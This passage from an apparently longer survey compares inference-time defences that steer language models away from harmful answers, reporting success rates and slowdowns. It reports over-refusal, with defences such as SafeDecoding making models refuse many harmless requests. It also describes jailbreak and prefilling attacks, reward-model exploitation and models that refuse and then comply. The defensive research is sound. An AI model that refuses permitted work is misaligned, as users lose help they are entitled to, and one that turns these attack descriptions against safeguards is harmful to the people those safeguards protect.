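Quamar and colleagues also found that candidates differ most at the beginning of an answer. They divided answers into four blocks and measured how much the reward varied between candidates in each block. The variance fell by nearly 46 percent from the first block to the second, and by more than 75 percent by the fourth. Generating extra candidates is therefore most likely to produce a better one in the first block.

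AdaSearch generates more candidates for early blocks and fewer for later ones. For example, it might generate 6, 3, 2 and 1 candidates for four blocks instead of 3 for each, so the total is still 12. After each block, it keeps the candidate with the highest reward.

On HarmfulQA, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with and without search. Across eight models, AdaSearch won 84 to 91 percent of the comparisons, and best-of-N with the same amount of computation won 75 to 83 percent. AdaSearch's advantage over best-of-N ranged from 5 to 14 percentage points. On DeepSeek 7B, AdaSearch produced more fluent text than best-of-N, but neighbouring sentences were less closely related, with a coherence score of 0.32 instead of 0.41.

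AdaBeam applies the same idea to beam search by narrowing the search as the answer grows. On four models, it won 79 to 86 percent of comparisons with ordinary generation, 2 to 5 points more than a constant-width search, which Quamar and colleagues equate with TreeBoN. A search that widened over time did worst, but concentrating almost all the effort at the start also lowered performance. AdaSearch performed best when it reduced the number of candidates by about half from each block to the next.

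AdaSearch may also shorten the wait for the first words. It never changes a block once it has chosen it, so the system could show that block while the model writes the next. Best-of-N can't show anything until it has compared the complete answers. The total time should be similar if the candidates run in parallel, since AdaSearch adds only a pause for scoring after each block. These tests did not include jailbreaks, and a prefilling attack would let the attacker write the opening, where AdaSearch does most of its searching.

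### When search exploits the reward model

A search that selects high-scoring drafts also favors drafts that the reward model has scored too high by mistake. Suppose half of 128 drafts are harmful, and each harmful draft has a 1 percent chance of mistakenly scoring higher than every safe draft. Best-of-N then returns a harmful answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for picking a draft at random. With only two drafts, one safe and one harmful, it returns the harmful one 1 percent of the time.

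Token-by-token search can also produce text that means very little. Ji and colleagues tested a version of ARGS that used only a cost model, which scores harm. When they applied it to Beaver, a safety-trained model, 98.4 percent of the answers counted as safe, but the average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01. Asked about selling counterfeit goods, the model began, "There are unfortunately been a significant and steady rise worldwide". Such text is harmless, and a reader cannot distinguish it from a clear refusal by its safety score alone.

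Giving the reward more weight doesn't always help either. As Khanov and colleagues raised the weight, w, the average reward increased and then fell, and the answers became less relevant to the prompt. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens that earn an immediate reward over tokens that make the whole answer good.

Wang and colleagues propose limiting the reward. Many alignment methods aim to change the probability of an answer y according to the rule

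p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where β controls how strongly the reward counts. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. With β at 1 and rewards of 1 and 2, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23 percent. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69 percent. Exaggerating the reward overcomes the model's bias, but larger rewards also push the model further from its normal behaviour, where the reward model is easier to exploit.

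Wang and colleagues therefore keep every reward between 0 and a maximum B. They prove that the best choice is then to give B to every answer whose original reward is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average original reward that the resulting model achieves. In practice, they use a smooth curve instead of a sudden jump, because a small scoring error near the threshold could otherwise switch the reward between 0 and B.

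This adjustment adds 0.27 ms per token to ARGS, or about 0.03 seconds for a 128-token answer. GPT-4 rated the adjusted answers at least as good as the originals in 67 percent of comparisons, but that includes ties, so the improvement may be modest. The adjustment preserves the order of the scores, so it can't correct a reward model that ranks a harmful answer above a safe one.

### A safety budget for each answer

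Many searches combine helpfulness and harm in a single score, so a very helpful answer can make up for being harmful. InferenceGuard, the method that Ji and colleagues propose, prevents this by giving each answer a safety budget. A cost model scores the text as it grows, and the system tracks the remaining budget z:

z_new = (z − c) / γ

Here c is the cost of the latest piece of text. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so dividing by it barely changes the remaining budget over a few steps. The budget starts at 10. After costs of 4 and 3, about 3 remains, and a continuation with a cost of 5 would exceed it. The system gives any answer that exceeds the budget a very large penalty, however helpful the answer is.

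The search generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and extends those, up to a total of 128 tokens. If no continuation stays within the budget, it tries again, avoiding tokens that the failed attempts used in the same positions. If that also fails, it proceeds with the continuations it has. In one version, a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters uses the main model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget.

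Ji and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this method is "almost surely" safe, meaning safe with probability 1. They treat the penalty as infinite, so any chance of an unsafe answer would make the expected penalty infinite. A strategy with a finite expected penalty must therefore stay within the budget with probability 1.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. A strategy that stays within the budget must exist, and the system must find the best one, which a search through a limited number of samples may not do. "Safe" means only that the cost model's scores stay within the budget, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm the cost model misses. The argument also assumes that costs are never negative, because otherwise later text could restore a budget that earlier text had used up. But many of the average costs Ji and colleagues report are negative.

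The table shows the results for Alpaca, which has no safety training, and for Beaver. "Budget" means that best-of-N or beam search used the same safety budget as InferenceGuard.

| Method | Alpaca, seconds | Alpaca, safe answers | Beaver, seconds | Beaver, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.1 | 29.5% | 1.2 | 75.9% |
| Best-of-200 with budget | 58 | 60.1% | 58 | 97.8% |
| Beam search with budget | 39 | 58.9% | 39 | 97.4% |
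| ARGS, helpfulness reward | 82 | 28.2% | 94 | 78.5% |
| InferenceGuard | 65 | 88.1% | 39 | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 71 | 91.0% | 39 | 100% |

On Alpaca, InferenceGuard with the critic tripled the share of safe answers but took 65 times as long as ordinary generation. Nine percent of the answers still exceeded the budget, so the practical system does not meet the theorem's guarantee. On Beaver, it took about 33 times as long as ordinary generation. Beam search with a budget took as long as InferenceGuard on Beaver but less time on Alpaca, which suggests that InferenceGuard often needed a second attempt on Alpaca, the less safe model.

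The gain on Beaver was much smaller because the budget alone raised best-of-N and beam search above 97 percent. ARGS barely improved safety on either model because its reward model scored helpfulness.

The same cost model guided the search and determined which answers counted as safe, as in Kim and colleagues' self-refinement tests. Ji and colleagues did not test jailbreaks and leave open whether the guarantee would hold against them.

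### Calibrating the penalty

A simpler approach subtracts a penalty from the reward, scoring each answer as r − λc, where r is its helpfulness and c its cost. Designers usually set λ by hand. LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, instead calculates it from the highest average cost that the operator will accept. Raising λ lowers the average cost, so a binary search can find the right value. This calibration happens only once, using sampled answers to a small set of prompts. After that, best-of-N runs as usual, except that each draft gets a cost score as well as a reward.

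The theory applies to methods that score complete answers, such as best-of-N. With token-by-token methods such as ARGS, the calculated λ is only a reasonable guess. The limit applies to the average cost, not to the cost of each answer. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful.

The average cost can be a misleading measure of safety. When Ji and colleagues used best-of-N on Alpaca with λ fixed at 5, going from 200 to 500 drafts lowered the average cost from −0.72 to −1.27, but the share of safe answers also fell, from 54.2 to 52.2 percent. The time rose from 58 to 145 seconds.

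Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama 3.2 3B with 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, using separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Best-of-N with the calibrated penalty weight, λ = 0.6, gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the inference-time methods. With no penalty, Best-of-N produced very harmful answers, while a λ of 2.0 made answers less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, achieved a better balance still. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q all produced less helpful answers than the model alone.

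When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge does not separate helpfulness from safety. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. A judge that merges the two would miss a trade-off between them, but it is still unclear whether people would notice the improvement that the specialised models measured.

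### Smoothing the risk over the whole answer

A penalty for each token can cause needless refusals if one alarming word outweighs everything around it. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAT, which uses a reward model to search among branches and smooths the risk signal over the whole sequence. In an answer that warns about household cleaners, "toxic" might have a risk of 0.9 and the three words around it 0.1 each. A simple average of the four would be 0.3, too low to suggest that the warning is harmful.

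Smoothing could also make a defence slower to react when an answer becomes harmful, because the earlier, harmless text holds the average down. Tan and colleagues tested SEAT on four sets of attacks and two sets of ordinary requests. They report that it resisted jailbreaks better than eight other methods and gave better answers to the ordinary requests.

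## Can correction stop after the first few tokens?

AdaSearch searches hardest at the start of an answer but continues until the end. A defence can instead stop correcting after two or three tokens and let the model write the rest at its normal speed. This works well against direct harmful requests and some jailbreaks, because whether a model refuses depends largely on how its answer begins. It works poorly when the harm comes later in the answer.

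### Refusal depends on the opening words

Safety-trained models begin their refusals in only a few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on 330 harmful instructions. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

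The researchers then tested the base versions of the two models, which have had no safety training, and supplied the first words of each answer. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Forced opening | Llama 2 base | Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Even a model trained only to continue text rarely follows an apology with instructions. Safety training can therefore achieve much of its effect just by making the model more likely to open with a refusal. To test whether this happens, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the base and chat models at every position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

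Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to training. The example refusals that people write don't start with harmful text and then switch to refusing. When a model is trained on its own answers, it soon learns to refuse from the first word, so training hardly ever penalises what it would write after a harmful opening.

Newer models also open their refusals predictably. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, collected refusals from eight models. Every refusal from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash began with "I". A defender can use this pattern to choose which openings to encourage, but it doesn't prove that the models' safety training is shallow, since a helpful answer can also begin with "I".

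If the first few tokens determine whether a response is safe, a defence needs to guide only those tokens, and doubling the time each one takes would barely delay the full response.

### How SafeDecoding changes two tokens

A jailbreak may make "Sure" the model's most probable first token, but tokens that begin a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", usually remain among the most probable. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model, the expert, to raise the probability of these tokens.

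The expert is a copy of the protected model with a small set of added weights. To train it, Xu and colleagues had the protected model answer 36 harmful requests twice each and used GPT-4 to select the clear refusals, which gave them at most 72 examples. Training takes less than a minute. They used the model's own refusals because training on text from elsewhere could change the expert's wording so much that a mixture of the two models would produce nonsense.

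SafeDecoding chooses each of the first m tokens as follows:

1. The original model and the expert both process the request and the answer so far.
2. The system takes the k most probable tokens from each model and raises k until the two lists share at least c tokens. It considers only the shared tokens.
3. It gives each of them the score P = p + α(p′ − p), where p is the original model's probability and p′ the expert's.
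4. It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

The original model then writes the rest alone. Xu and colleagues set m to 2, α to 3 and c to 5.

This is the usual formula for mixing in a safety model, but with an unusually large α. At α = 1, the result would equal the expert's probabilities. At α = 3, the system triples the difference between the two models. Suppose they share three tokens that account for all the probability:

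| First token | Jailbreak: original | Expert | Result | Harmless question: original | Expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 60% | 45% | 15% | 70% | 66% | 58% |
| "I" | 25% | 35% | 55% | 20% | 22% | 26% |
| "Sorry" | 15% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 12% | 16% |

For the jailbreak, "Sure" is still the expert's most likely token, so switching to the expert would change nothing under greedy decoding. But the expert's probability for "Sure" is 15 points lower than the original model's, and tripling that difference puts "I" first. For the harmless question, the two models' probabilities are nearly the same, and "Sure" stays first. If the probabilities differ greatly, the formula can produce a negative number for a token, but greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used, never picks such a token.

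On Vicuna 7B, the GCG attack's success rate fell from 100 to 4 percent. AutoDAN's fell from 88 percent to zero, and that of PAIR, which uses another language model to refine the jailbreak, fell from 88 to 4 percent. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general instructions marked out of 10, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63. When the expert was used for the whole answer, PAIR succeeded more often, 18 percent of the time. The MT-Bench score was also lower, at 3.46, because the expert refused many harmless requests.

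The delay is small but longer than two extra decoding steps, because the expert also has to process the prompt. If prefill takes half a second and the expert runs after the original model, the first token appears after 1 second instead of 0.5, and the whole answer takes 5.02 seconds instead of 4.5. Running the two models at the same time avoids most of this wait. Xu and colleagues measured a 3 to 7 percent increase in time per token.

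SafeDecoding depends on refusals that the model has already learned. With SafeDecoding, Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety restrictions, still complied with 66 percent of AdvBench requests, down from 90 percent. Gu and colleagues also found that SafeDecoding worked less well on models from 2024. It reduced the average success rate of eight jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 7B from 51 to 29 percent, and on Gemma 2 9B it often produced empty answers.

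### Refusing and then complying

A model that starts by refusing can still comply. In 31 of 250 responses, a model using SafeDecoding first rejected the harmful request and then carried it out. Xu and colleagues call these cases rare, but they are about one in eight responses.

Their main measure of attack success, a search for refusal phrases, cannot detect this failure. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, are more informative. On Guanaco, another 2023 model, SafeDecoding cut the success rate of the DeepInception jailbreak from 100 to 2 percent, but the average rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. Some responses that contained a refusal phrase must still have been harmful.

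The same problem can make an undefended model look safe. When Gu and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 7B with AutoDAN, the phrase search counted 18 percent of the attacks as successful, but GPT-4 gave the responses an average harm score of 4.34 out of 5.

A defence can guide more tokens to prevent a model from switching to an unsafe response. This adds little delay if each guided token takes only a few extra milliseconds, but the right number of tokens to guide varies between models.

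### Combining models with different vocabularies

SafeDecoding requires both models to use the same tokens. A company with a medical model from one family and a well-aligned small model from another can't mix their probabilities directly, because token 500 may stand for different text in each. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed AlignBeam for this situation. It needs no training, and the safety model in their main tests has 3 billion parameters.

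AlignBeam translates between the vocabularies through text. At each step, it takes the safety model's 50 most probable tokens, converts each into ordinary characters and looks up how the main model would encode them. If the result is a single token, that token gets the score

α × p_safe + (1 − α) × p_main

With α at 0.5, a candidate token with a probability of 60 percent under the safety model and 10 percent under the main model scores 35 percent. If the main model needs several tokens for the same text, the default version drops the candidate. This happens to about 12 percent of candidates when the models come from different families. The system then rescales the remaining scores. A harmful opening that isn't among the safety model's 50 candidates can't be chosen, whatever its probability under the main model.

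AlignBeam produces an answer in three phases:

1. **Priming.** Both models process the request, and the K highest-scoring first tokens become the openings of K separate answers, called beams.
2. **Mixing.** The system extends each beam with the best mixed token at every step, until the models have chosen N tokens together.
3. **Completion.** The main model finishes every beam alone. A small language model then judges each one for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system returns the safest.

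If the judge rates none of the beams as safe enough, the system still returns the one with the lowest harm score. The default settings are K = 3 and N = 6.

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of mixed tokens on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. They counted refusals by searching for phrases. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

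| Mixed tokens | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.5% | 13.8% | 11.0% | 1× |
| 0 | 30.4% | 17.4% | 14.7% | 5.7× |
| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 22.7% | 4.8× |
| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 22.8% | 5.1× |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% | 32.4% | 5.8× |

Mixing the first three tokens brings nearly all the benefit, which supports the finding about shallow alignment. Mixing more tokens mainly makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The slowdown hardly depends on how many tokens are mixed. It is high even when none are, probably because the harmful answers are long, whereas AlignBeam cuts an answer short once it opens with a refusal.

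These figures overstate how much harm the defence prevents, because the phrase search counts the base model's incoherent but harmless replies as compliance. With the default settings, AdvBench refusals rose by 77 points on the phrase search, from 17.5 to 94.4 percent, while harmless answers rose by 46 points on a separate classifier, from 52.5 to 98.3 percent. The phrase search shows the larger gain here, although Chawla and colleagues describe it as the conservative measure.

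AlignBeam also did better than SafeDecoding when the two models shared a vocabulary. On Qwen2.5 7B without safety training, the classifier labeled 98.2 percent of HarmBench answers harmless with AlignBeam and 87.4 percent with SafeDecoding.

Six mixed tokens were too few for DeepSeek-Math 7B, a model trained for mathematics. It completed the refusal it had been given and then answered the harmful request. Its training had taught it to solve whatever the user asked, but not what should follow "I cannot help with that". Raising the number of mixed tokens, N, to 20 made this much less common but did not eliminate it.

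### What the extra beams buy

With three beams, AlignBeam slowed Llama 3.1 8B by about 5×, from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds per answer. Completing the beams took 69 percent of the time, mixing 30 percent and priming 1 percent. With one beam and no judge, the slowdown was about 2×.

The completion phase took about 11.7 seconds, slightly longer than generating three ordinary answers one after another, so the test system probably completed the three beams in sequence. A server with spare capacity could generate them as a batch and avoid much of this delay. The text translation could also be faster, because each token always has the same counterpart and the system could look it up in a table prepared in advance.

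Chawla and colleagues estimate that a single beam provides about 80 percent of the safety gain, so the other two beams and the judge would more than double the time for the remaining fifth. Another of their tests suggests that the extra beams and the judge add even less. Without the judge, the system returned the beam with the highest mixed score, which is the same beam a single-beam system would write, and it refused more harmful requests on four of the five test sets. AdvBench refusals rose from 94.4 to 97.9 percent. Refusals fell only on WildJailbreak, a set of long and indirect jailbreaks, from 19.7 to 18.7 percent. The 80 percent estimate comes from a version that also mixed only three tokens instead of six.

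The judge appears to reduce over-refusal. Without it, refusals on XSTest rose from 40.0 to 46.4 percent. But repeating the standard test with different random seeds gave results between 40.0 and 45.6 percent, so the difference could be largely chance. The figures may also include correct refusals, because Chawla and colleagues ran all 450 XSTest questions, 200 of which are harmful.

The judge may be more valuable when the safety model is weak. Replacing the safety model with its base version, which has had no safety training, lowered AdvBench refusals from 94.4 to 69.4 percent. This is still far above the undefended model's 17.5 percent, presumably in part because of the choice between beams.

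Over-refusal comes mainly from the safety model. In the standard configuration, AlignBeam raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests, from 11.0 to 22.3 percent, and lowering α did little to help. When Chawla and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 0.75 in a separate run, AdvBench refusals rose from 41.2 to 93.5 percent, but OR-Bench-Hard refusals stayed between 18 and 20 percent. Using a smaller safety model to save time can make over-refusal worse. Qwen2.5 7B refused 62.8 percent of OR-Bench-Hard requests with a 0.5-billion-parameter safety model, compared with 41.1 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one.

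AlignBeam can also harm a model that has already had safety training. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2 to 52.0 percent. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the mixing disrupts how the model processes long prompts.

### Fixed openings need no second model

The simplest way to control how an answer opens is to write the opening in advance. Chawla and colleagues tested this on the base Llama 3.1 8B model by starting every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and letting the model continue. JBB-Benign is a set of 100 harmless requests.

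| Defence | HarmBench refused | AdvBench refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | JBB-Benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed opening | 82.0% | 97.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| AlignBeam, three beams | 79.6% | 94.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

With the fixed opening, the model refused slightly more requests of every kind than it did with AlignBeam. The difference on JBB-Benign was only three requests, so most of AlignBeam's effect on this model could come simply from starting the response with a refusal.

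The fixed opening is less practical than these numbers suggest. It contains "I cannot", one of the phrases that count as a refusal, so the search for refusals must have covered only the text after the opening, or every answer would have counted as one. A user with a harmless question would still see the opening, even if the model went on to help. In principle, a fixed opening adds almost no delay because the model can process it together with the prompt, but Chawla and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.4 to 3.2× on their system.

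D-STT, proposed by Gu and colleagues, forces only the first token, which leaves more room for a helpful answer than a longer forced opening does. The token is one that the model already uses to begin refusals, usually "I", and the model can continue with "I can't help with that" or "I would start by". Generation took 1.02 times as long per token on Llama 2. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average success rate of the eight jailbreaks fell from 51 percent to 15 percent, which is about half the rate with SafeDecoding.

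Forcing even one token has side effects. With D-STT, Gemma 2 9B refused 20.8 percent of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 12.0 percent. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 72.0 to 63.4 percent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 58.5 to 51.8 percent on Gemma 2, even after Gu and colleagues removed the introductory sentences that the forced token had caused. A programmer would probably notice this loss, though Gu and colleagues call it "extremely marginal". Mathematics scores on the two models did not change.

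### Adding the refusal only when a check fails

A system can avoid most of these side effects by checking the request first and forcing a refusal only when the request looks dangerous. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) bases this check on gradients, which show how each of the model's weights would have to change to make a given reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar patterns of changes, so the system can use the pattern to check a request without changing any weights.

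The method first uses ten harmless and ten harmful example prompts to find the groups of weights whose gradients are alike for harmful prompts but different for harmless ones. When a new request arrives, the method computes one gradient for the reply "Sure" and another for "Sorry", and compares both with the stored pattern for harmful prompts. It flags the request only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. For flagged requests, it begins the answer with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue. Other requests go to the model unchanged.

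Chiniya and colleagues report an added latency of 15 to 20 ms. The time to first token rose from 87 to 100 ms on Llama 2 7B, from 101 to 119 ms on Mixtral and from 80 to 95 ms on Qwen2 7B. If an answer takes several seconds, the added latency is less than half a percent of the total time. This is surprisingly low, because the method computes two gradients, and each usually takes longer than a forward pass. They acknowledge that the gradients require extra time and memory.

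The method was compared with SafeDecoding and GradSafe, an earlier detector that uses only the "Sure" gradient. ToxicChat contains requests from real users. The table shows averages over several models.

| Method | ToxicChat: attack success | ToxicChat: over-refusal | XSTest: attack success | XSTest: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 32.3% | 15.5% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| SafeDecoding | 7.4% | 62.9% | 0% | 45.1% |
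| GradSafe | 33.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 27.3% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 3.3% |

On ToxicChat, SafeDecoding blocked the most attacks but refused nearly two thirds of the harmless requests. Xu and colleagues had found almost no loss of quality, but they tested on general instructions, which seldom resemble harmful ones.

The low over-refusal rates of the two gradient methods are misleading. The undefended models refused 57.6 percent of the harmless XSTest questions. Gradient-Controlled Decoding passes unflagged questions to these same models, so users would still get many of those refusals. The 3.3 percent apparently counts only the questions that the detector flagged. Attack success may be overstated, because the model may refuse a harmful request that the detector missed. The table therefore compares detectors alone with complete systems.

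On Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, the detector missed 22.5 percent of harmful ToxicChat requests and flagged 13.8 percent of harmless ones. Its mistakes often involve topic words, as when it flagged "How do I whittle a knife?" Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding borderline harmless questions to the example prompts.

Chiniya and colleagues call the refusal guaranteed because the system inserts it regardless of the sampling settings. This guarantee covers only the inserted words, and the model still writes the rest. It could therefore refuse and then comply, as models with SafeDecoding sometimes did.

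### When the harm comes later

Guiding only the first few tokens does little when the harmful part of a request emerges gradually, because the main model is generating without guidance by the time the answer becomes harmful. Averaged over five models, AlignBeam raised refusals by 53 points on AdvBench but by only 1.5 on WildJailbreak. The tests used only single requests of up to 200 tokens, and none of the attacks targeted AlignBeam itself.

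Prefilling attacks bypass the defence where it is strongest, at the opening of the answer, because the attacker writes those tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) forced several models to start their AdvBench answers with 25 harmful tokens. Refusal rates fell from almost 100 percent to below 10 percent, even for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

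One remedy gives the model another chance to refuse every 100 tokens. The system makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer, reusing the KV cache, and adds the marker that normally opens the model's turn. When the model refused during training, the refusal almost always came after this marker, so adding it again tends to make the model reconsider the request. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If it refuses, the system shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise the system discards the copy and continues the original answer.

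With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. If the system paused for every check, the extra tokens would make a long answer take up to 1.2 times as long. A second version runs one forward pass over the inserted marker, without generating text, and applies a simple classifier to the resulting activations. This would add only about 1 percent to the time. Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates near 100 percent for this version on every open-weight model they tested, with up to 2,500 harmful tokens. However, a streaming system could show the user up to 100 harmful tokens between checks.

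Harm can also come late in a conversation, when an attacker spreads a request over several innocent-looking messages until it seems natural for the model to open its reply helpfully. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model begin each reply with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply that followed was safe, so the difficulty is getting the model to make the right decision.

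On five sets of multi-turn attacks, prompting alone raised the share of safe replies from 59.9 to 66.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1 to 71.8 percent for Qwen3 8B. Training the models to make the decision correctly raised the shares to 90.4 and 93.4 percent, but over-refusal on XSTest doubled for Llama and more than tripled for Qwen. The assessment also delays every reply, even to harmless messages. If it takes 50 tokens at 20 ms each, and the system hides it from the user, each reply starts one second later.

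## Can a second model guide every token cheaply?

SafeDecoding uses its second model for only two tokens. Guiding the whole answer also covers harm that emerges later, but the second model must then run at every step. In the running example, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds. A second model of equal size that runs after the first adds 0.04 seconds if it guides two tokens and 4 seconds if it guides all 200. A much smaller second model avoids most of this delay, and some designs use it to produce the answer faster than would be possible without a defence.

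### One model with two opposed prompts

Contrastive decoding scores the next token twice, once under conditions that favour good text and once under conditions that favour bad text, and subtracts the second score from the first. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, applied this to safety with a single model and two prompts. The safeguarding prompt encourages the model to refuse harmful requests, and the adversarial prompt encourages it to comply with anything. Both are strings of numbers that training adjusts directly, which takes less than three minutes per model and leaves the model's weights alone. At every step, the model reads the request under each prompt, and the system combines the logits:

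logit = logit_safeguarding − α × logit_adversarial

Suppose "Sure" has a logit of 3 under the safeguarding prompt and "Sorry" has 2, so the model would still comply. Under the adversarial prompt, the logits are 5 and −1. With α at 0.5, subtracting half of each adversarial logit lowers "Sure" to 0.5 and raises "Sorry" to 2.5, so the model refuses.

*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the work, tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on five sets of direct harmful requests. The average share of harmless answers was 71.4 percent with an ordinary safety prompt and 92.4 percent with the contrastive method. The least safe models gained the most, with a version of Llama 2 without safety training rising from 50.4 to 92.2 percent. The safety-trained chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3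 already gave harmless answers 98 to 100 percent of the time, so on these requests a second pass at every token would prevent at most two harmful answers in a hundred.

Zhang and colleagues report no timings. The closest measurement comes from He and colleagues, who found a 2.0× slowdown for RCAD, an anti-copying method that also runs one model twice per token, with different contexts.

A server with spare capacity may be able to avoid that doubling. Both passes use the same weights, so it could process the two prompts as a batch and read the weights once. The batch would still need two KV caches, and on a busy server the second prompt would take the place of another user's request.

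### Subtracting a harmful model

Two different models of equal size can't share a read of the weights. They have to run in turn or on separate chips, which shortens the wait but doubles the hardware. SafeInfer, a defence by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEINFER*, needs such a pair. It has two parts:

1. **Steering.** The system adds a fixed vector to the activations at one layer. Banerjee and colleagues computed this vector from about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers.
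2. **Contrast.** A second model of the same family, fine-tuned on about 100 harmful answers, reads the same text. For each token, the system takes the higher of the two models' probabilities, rescales these values to add up to 1, and subtracts 99 percent of the result from the steered model's probability.

If the steered model gives "Sure" 55 percent and "Sorry" 45 percent, and the harmful model gives them 90 and 10, the higher value is 90 for "Sure" and 45 for "Sorry". Rescaled to total 100, these become 67 and 33. After the subtraction, "Sure" scores −11 and "Sorry" scores +12, so the model refuses.

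Banerjee and colleagues also tested each part alone. The table shows attack success rates for the chat version of Llama 2 7B on three sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | TechHazardQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 49.1% | 43.0% |
| Steering only | 14.6% | 23.6% | 45.6% |
| Contrast only | 1.9% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| Both | 2.7% | 3.6% | 6.1% |

Most of the protection comes from the contrast, which needs a second forward pass. Steering alone adds almost no time, but it achieved much less and made the model slightly less safe on TechHazardQA. Against jailbreaks based on AdvBench, the full method cut the success rate of PAIR from 52 to 2 percent and that of GCG from 37 to 7 percent. It worked less well on Mistral 7B, where it cut the success rate of AdvBench requests from 65 to 21.5 percent.

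SafeInfer raised Llama 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 17.8 to 20.1 percent, compared with 80.3 percent under SafeDecoding. Banerjee and colleagues give no timings either. By the arithmetic above, SafeInfer should take about twice as long as ordinary generation on one chip.

### A small model adds more time than arithmetic

Anchored Decoding (He et al.) pairs a large model with a small "safe" one, trained only on openly licensed text. It blends the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the large model as it can within a budget for how far the whole answer may diverge from the safe model. Each token adds to the budget, and any unused amount carries over. With a budget of 1 unit per token, an answer that uses 0.2 and 0.3 on its first two tokens has 2.5 available for the third. If the prompt looks like a passage the large model has memorised, the budget starts below zero, so the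 answer follows the safe model more closely at first.

He and colleagues timed the method on two H200 chips, using models with 70 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap also combine the same two models, but in different ways.

| Method | Operations per token | Time to first token | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 140 billion | 181 ms | 1× |
| Anchored Decoding | 143.6 billion | 196 ms | 1.1× |
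| TokenSwap | 143.6 billion | 204 ms | 1.3× |
| CP-Fuse | 143.6 billion | 211 ms | 1.3× |
| RCAD (large model twice) | 280 billion | 224 ms | 2.0× |

The small model's weights are only 2.6 percent of the size of the large model's, and the extra arithmetic is the same share, so neither can account for delays of 10 to 30 percent. For a 200-token answer, a 2.6 percent delay would be 0.1 seconds, whereas the measured slowdowns correspond to 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. That leaves the work of running two models in step and combining their outputs as the explanation for most of the delay.

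When the small model wrote biographies alone, only 9 percent of its factual claims were correct. Anchored Decoding reached 53 percent while removing at least three quarters of the excess copying. He and colleagues suggest using the same mechanism for other safety rules, but they did not test it on harmful requests.

### How speculative sampling saves time

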